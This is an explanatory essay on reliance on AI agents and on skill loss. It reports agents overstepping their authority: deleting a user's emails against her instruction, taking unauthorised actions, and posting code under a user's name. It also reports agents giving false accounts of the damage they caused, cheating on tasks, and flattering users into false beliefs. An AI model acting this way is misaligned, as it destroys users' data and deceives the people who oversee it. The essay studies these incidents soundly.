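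Yue noticed the problem while it was happening, but the messages she sent from her phone did not stop the agent, which was running on a Mac mini elsewhere. The messages went to the same agent that was already acting against her instruction. One asked it to describe what it was doing, which is a natural first reaction but takes time while the deletions continue. She eventually ran to the computer to stop it.

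Over-trust only partly explains this incident. She trusted the agent more than was warranted on the large inbox, but she had also tested it, set a condition and watched it work. These precautions were weak because they all depended on the agent following her instructions. If she had given the agent read-only access to her email, the mailbox would have rejected the deletions even if the agent had lost her instructions. A stop button that worked from her phone and cut off the agent's access would also have limited the damage.

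Hindsight may make her decisions look worse than they were. A few weeks of testing on a small inbox seems obviously inadequate after the deletion, but it might have looked unusually careful if nothing had gone wrong. Nobody would have written about it in that case.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where users report problems with software. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage.

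The researchers sorted the causes by where they arose, and a report could have several.

| Contributing cause | Reports out of 290 |
|---|---|
| The model, for example a wrong action or an ignored instruction | 168 |
| The software around the model, for example a filter that missed a dangerous command | 218 |
| The user's review | 105 |
| – the user had switched on automatic approval | 80 |
| – the approval prompt was uninformative | 31 |

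Only some of the 105 reports involving the user's review could reflect over-trust. A user who switches on automatic approval may trust the agent too much, or may be tired of answering hundreds of prompts. Uninformative prompts are a different problem, because even a user who reads the whole prompt may not know what they are approving. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

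The reports are also consistent with Yue's explanation, but they can't confirm it. In 56 of them, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 the model had the instruction and ignored it, and in 28 the software had removed the instruction during a long session, with some reports in both groups. A more obedient model could fix the first problem but not the second.

Users also can't count on the agent to tell them about damage. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that recorded this, but that figure is probably too high for agents in general, because people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

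The 80 cases involving automatic approval make up 28% of the reports, but they don't prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic found that users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks bypassed. If that share held for other agents, automatic approval would appear in about a quarter of the reports even if it made no difference. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many sessions ran with and without it, and how many of each caused damage. For the same reason, researchers can't tell from the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex which is safer.

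*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. Because the catalogue includes only incidents in which agents acted against the user's intention, it makes agents look like the main problem, just as a collection of careless approvals would make users look like the main problem.

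Zhong and colleagues propose relying less on approval before each command. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent found and reversed the damage itself. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate layer for the user to review. This would prevent many file losses, but the user still has to spot a bad change in the final review, and the experiments on finished work suggest that people often won't.

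### How often agents overstep in tests

Benchmarks can measure how often problems occur, which incident reports can't, because researchers count every run. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), by researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and a third university, tested how often agents act without their users' authorisation. It ran four models in three kinds of agent software, each with two settings for how much reasoning they did. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination.

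SmarterArticles describes one case behind the tests, in which an agent is allowed to read a developer forum to solve a programming error but instead posts a reply under the user's name that includes sensitive code. In the tests, agents overstepped about as often when the action caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than in response to planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so users who watch only for attacks would miss much of the overreach.

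The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security startup, reports how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the rates in December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs.

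Both tests ran agents without users, so they don't measure people's trust or whether people would intervene. But researchers need reliability figures like these to tell over-trust from justified trust. Suppose two people trust their agents equally and let them work unchecked on 100 tasks like Gray Swan's. The one using GPT-6.2 Astra would expect about one case of cheating, and the one using Gemini 3.8 Flash about 63. The same trust might be reasonable in the first case and reckless in the second, but researchers couldn't tell the two apart from a survey that asked only how much people trusted "AI agents".

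The rates don't carry over directly to everyday uses such as searching for flights, because the researchers chose situations that tempt agents to misbehave. The rates also depend heavily on the tasks. SmarterArticles lists Gemini 3.8 Flash among the four models in the authorisation tests, where no combination overstepped in more than 26.6% of runs. The same model cheated more than twice as often in Gray Swan's scenarios. Still, the gap between models is a good reason for users to find out which one their agent uses.

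### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the person nearest to an automated system's failure can take the blame for it, even with little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's account, blaming the nearest person can similarly protect the system and its makers.

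Yue's case partly fits. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a reply that began by reminding her she was a safety and alignment specialist. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". But according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, many other people said that if this could happen to her, less technical users would have little chance of stepping in.

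Blaming the agent can also hide the decisions that people made. The Daily Star's headline, *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, is typical. "Rogue" makes the agent sound like a disobedient employee and draws attention away from the software's ability to delete email without a separate confirmation, and from Yue's decision to connect it to her real inbox.

People can interpret the same incident differently. In a case from Zhong and colleagues, a programmer turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An employer might call this user error. The researchers attribute it to rigid protection, because the programmer apparently had no way to allow the harmless deletions and still block the rest. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them affects whether the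 company retrains the programmer or changes the software.

Investigators can assign blame more fairly by asking what the person could have known and done at the time. Someone who approved `python3 setup.py` with no way to see its effects deserves little blame, even though their approval allowed the damage. They deserve much less than someone who approved a command after reading a clear warning that it would erase a shared database. Incident reports often leave out what was on the screen, and without that, investigators can't tell the two cases apart.

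## What reliance does to skill and independence over time

Most studies so far lasted between an hour and a few months. Over years, reliance could also change people by taking away practice or by shaping what they believe and want. A randomised trial shows that people learn less about a new tool when they can have an AI do the work. The evidence that people lose existing skills is much weaker, and there is no direct evidence yet on whether people who use an agent get worse at supervising it over the years.

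### Two parts of human autonomy

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means someone's beliefs, values and reasons are their own and do not come from manipulation or another distorting influence. Agency means they can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. Prunkl also counts losing the competence to make decisions as a loss of agency.

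Delegation can increase a person's agency while weakening their authenticity. Suppose a nurse who wants to stop working shifts lets an agent look for jobs and apply for them. In three months it sends 200 applications instead of the 20 she would have managed, so she gets more interviews and more real choices. But the agent shows her only adverts from employers that tend to reply quickly, most of them private clinics. By spring she believes she always wanted to work in a private clinic. Philosophers call it adaptive preference formation when people come to want the options in front of them. Her agency may also suffer later if she forgets how to judge an advert or write an application.

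Prunkl describes a test from the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. The nurse's choice of job can't show whether her preference meets this test. Someone would have to show her how the agent chose the adverts and then ask whether she still wants the clinic job. Researchers could also tell the analysts that their agent took sides by coin flip and ask which choices they still stand by.

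### Satellite navigation and spatial memory

Satellite navigation (GPS) is a useful comparison because many people have relied on it for a mental task for years. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one maze, participants learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. People who had learned where the objects were in the landscape could still find them, but those who had learned a rule such as "go left at the pyramids" went wrong.

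Drivers who had used GPS for more hours in their lives did slightly worse on five of 11 measures. The correlations ran from −0.20 to −0.26, so GPS use accounted for about 4% to 7% of the variation between people on those five. The other six measures had no significant relationship with GPS use.

About three years later, 13 of the drivers took the tests again. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second test with re-paired paths (a correlation of −0.68) and at drawing a map of the maze (−0.52). These correlations are large but very imprecise with only 13 people, and 15 of the 22 correlations between GPS habits and changes in performance were not significant.

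Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their sense of direction lower than other people did and so were probably not using GPS to make up for a weakness. But these ratings were a poor guide to performance. They had no significant relationship with results in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse after the researchers re-paired the paths. A driver could therefore be bad at navigating, use GPS for that reason, and still report a good sense of direction. In the follow-up, the confidence interval for the same check ran from −0.92 to 0.98, which is so wide that the result is almost uninformative.

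Later results are mixed. In *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024), 61 people learned the layout of a virtual environment, and those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34). How often people used turn-by-turn directions was not significantly related to their performance. Topete and colleagues say their data can't show whether GPS weakens navigation or weak navigators choose GPS. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no link between relying on GPS and performance. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* found that healthy older adults who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests.

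*GPS use and navigation ability*, a meta-analysis by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, found that GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the surroundings, but not with a poorer ability to find the way (estimate 0.07, interval −0.28 to 0.41). However, 69% of the studies had a moderate to high risk of bias. In experiments that Topete and colleagues review, people also learned less about a place when they followed a device through it. There is therefore better evidence that GPS users don't learn the route than that they forget how to navigate, which would be a much greater loss. Similarly, someone whose agent books every trip will probably know less about current fares, but may still be able to look them up.

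### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

Doctors are a harder test of skill loss, because they start with years of practice. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

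Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may look less carefully.

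Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the marker on the screen, which would be closer to complacency than to deskilling. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations. A habit of attention might recover after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Clinics could find out by introducing AI at randomly chosen dates and testing all their doctors without it at regular intervals, including after a break from AI.

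### Learning to code with an assistant

The strongest causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). The participants were 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group could use a sidebar AI assistant that would write correct code on request, and the other coded by hand. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which they had known about from the start.

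The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, a gap of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant. The quiz gap was widest on debugging questions, which were about finding and diagnosing errors in code. People who coded by hand ran into more errors, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors taught them to debug.

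Anthropic, where the trial took place, also published how different uses of the assistant compared.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
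| Handed over all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it debug and check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. People chose how to use the assistant, and someone who likes to understand things would probably do well with any tool, so the difference doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning. Assigning people at random to one way of using the assistant would settle this.

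Because the assistant was assigned at random, the trial does show that access to it reduced learning, as measured by a quiz straight after half an hour with an unfamiliar library. It does not show that experienced programmers forget what they know, or that the gap would still be there a month later. The assistant also responded only when asked, and the trial did not test a coding agent that edits and runs the files itself. Such an agent makes it easier to hand over everything, so the average loss could be larger.

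Other studies have weaker designs but similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking, but people still chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have been more inclined to. People also did worse on their own later than their results with AI suggested. An employer who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate their skill when choosing whom to put in charge of an agent.

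*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed a pattern typical of the AI era improved more slowly, but users linked to the teams for two elite contests did not. One explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising. But the pattern is only an indirect sign of AI use, and very able programmers may improve regardless of the tools they use.

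*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. The paper explains that the question is hard to settle because trials can measure what people learn only in small groups, and the usage records that cover huge numbers of people don't measure learning.

### Conversations that may distort beliefs and choices

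The findings above concern competence, which is part of agency. The largest source of evidence on authenticity is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. These were consumer chats, and few would count as work by an agent. The researchers looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values.

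A small model first removed conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical requests. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, these ratings describe the potential for distortion. The larger model separately checked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting sending a message that Claude had written.

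| What the conversation could distort | What counted as severe | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across their life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

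The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations make up the 0.076%. Fabrication was rare, and false beliefs most often came from Claude enthusiastically agreeing with something the user already suspected. In some conversations, Claude told people that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them.

Figures this small depend heavily on the classifier's accuracy. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, those errors alone would produce the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it on all but the severe ones. The counts of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice has little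 reason to come back and say so.

The risk depended much more on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Relying on agents therefore seems more likely to weaken programmers' skills than to distort their values, but the reverse may be true for someone who lets an agent answer personal messages.

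Distortion was also more likely when the user treated Claude as an authority or depended on it to get through the day. This looks like over-trust, but it is hard to tell whether the distortion or the reliance came first, and the same model rated both from the same transcript.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that ratings reflect what people like in the moment rather than what serves them later, or that many people simply want to defer. The transcripts fit the first explanation quite well. Users usually asked for a verdict or a script, got it, and seldom objected. Someone who likes a drafted break-up message has good reason to give it a thumbs-up, because they haven't yet sent it and seen the result. Some users who sent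 such messages later wrote "it wasn't me". Most people who came to hold a false belief went on believing it, so they would have had no reason to give a low rating even later.

This is a problem for developers who train models on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that is used in training to score replies and was built to rate helpful, honest and harmless ones higher. It sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for distortion.

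An agent could make it more common for users to regret sending messages the AI wrote. In a chat, the user has to copy a message and send it, which gives them a few seconds to notice that it doesn't sound like them. An agent with access to their email can send it without that pause, unless it has to ask first.

### Whether lost skill makes people worse supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues claim that oversight degrades the overseer, a modern version of Bainbridge's irony. Their claim depends on several steps, some of which have much better support than others.

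| Step in the argument | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People who rely on an agent practise less | They hand over the work they would have practised on | Strong, unless they practise elsewhere |
| People who practise less learn less | Shen and Tamkin's trial | Good, but only for the first half hour |
| People who practise less lose skills they had | The GPS and endoscopy studies | Suggestive |
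| Less skilled people miss more errors | Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment | One correlation among 36 people |
| Experience with agents doesn't make up for lost skill | The same experiment | Weak |
| Long-term users catch fewer errors than they used to | None | No direct evidence |

The fourth step connects skill to supervision. In the experiment on finished code, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who rated themselves better at Python fixed more of the hidden defects, with a correlation of 0.34. Better programmers may also be more careful people, but the result makes sense because finding most of these defects meant reading code or inventing a test that would expose them. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions also support this step, since they measured something close to what a supervisor of a coding agent has to do.

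The fifth step matters because practice at supervising might substitute for practice at programming. Someone who reviews an agent's code every day could become very good at it. In a study of 36 people, those who often handed tasks to agents caught no more hidden defects than those who rarely did, which counts against this idea. But a study that small could easily miss a moderate benefit, and the frequent delegators may not have been reviewing much.

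The only evidence for the last step is personal accounts. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who said, "my coding skills are getting rusty", and blamed generating everything with AI. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the interview whether this person now misses errors they would have caught two years ago.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about people who never acquire the skill. The evidence for this concern is better, because Shen and Tamkin's participants were new to the library. It suggests that companies should worry more about junior staff than about experienced programmers, who already have the skill and would lose it slowly.

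An employer could test the whole argument by randomly assigning new programmers to use agents either every workday or four days a week, with the fifth day spent working without them. After a year, both groups would review the same agent-written code with the same planted defects, and the employer would compare their results with a similar test from their first week. If the daily users caught fewer defects than the other group, the argument would have the direct support it now lacks. The experiment would also show managers whether one day a week of unaided practice is enough to maintain the skill.

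### The case for delegating

People can hand over a task without losing their autonomy. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl gives the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to buy her groceries and choose what he likes. Sarah keeps her autonomy because she chose to ask and knew what she was asking for. Prunkl applies the same reasoning to AI systems. She adds that everyone depends on electricity and on other people, so if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it.

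People can lose some skills without much harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people miss now that they have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them, or to act on their values.

Delegation can also let people do work that was previously beyond them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described work with AI that they could not have done before. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI coding tools, and the survey did not measure how good the work was. Choudhuri also warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so people who use it to work beyond their expertise have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

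Agents can give disabled people a more basic kind of independence. Someone who can't use a mouse or read a crowded web page may otherwise have to ask a relative to book a trip. Using an agent would replace dependence on a relative with dependence on software, which many people would prefer because they could travel without explaining their plans to their family. A study that measured only what people can do unaided would not capture this benefit. The research on older drivers found a link between GPS use and driving mobility, which hints at a similar benefit, though people who drive more also have more use for GPS.

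This defence works only if people choose freely to delegate, and at work they may not. Another of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that without AI tools "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools". Programmers can't easily spend a week coding by hand if their deadlines are set for people who use agents. The choice also has to be informed. Unlike Sarah, who knows that John will pick the food, the nurse doesn't know that her agent is narrowing what she sees.

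Prunkl cites a proposal by Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls that people should be free to decide what to delegate to AI and to reverse that decision later. Losing a skill damages autonomy most when people want to reverse the decision, because being able to turn the AI off is of little use to someone who can no longer do the work, or who doesn't have the months it would take to relearn it.

How much a lost skill matters also depends on whether anyone would notice the machine failing. Buijsman argues that professionals can lose autonomy in their own field when an AI system gives no reliable sign that it has gone wrong. A driver whose GPS fails ends up at the wrong address and can ask for directions, but a doctor may never learn of a missed adenoma, or a programmer of a bug that the tests didn't catch. It makes sense to keep practising the skills that reveal this kind of failure and to let some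 of the others go. The traveller to Oslo can safely forget how to find cheap fares, but still needs to read a booking closely enough to notice that it doesn't include a suitcase.
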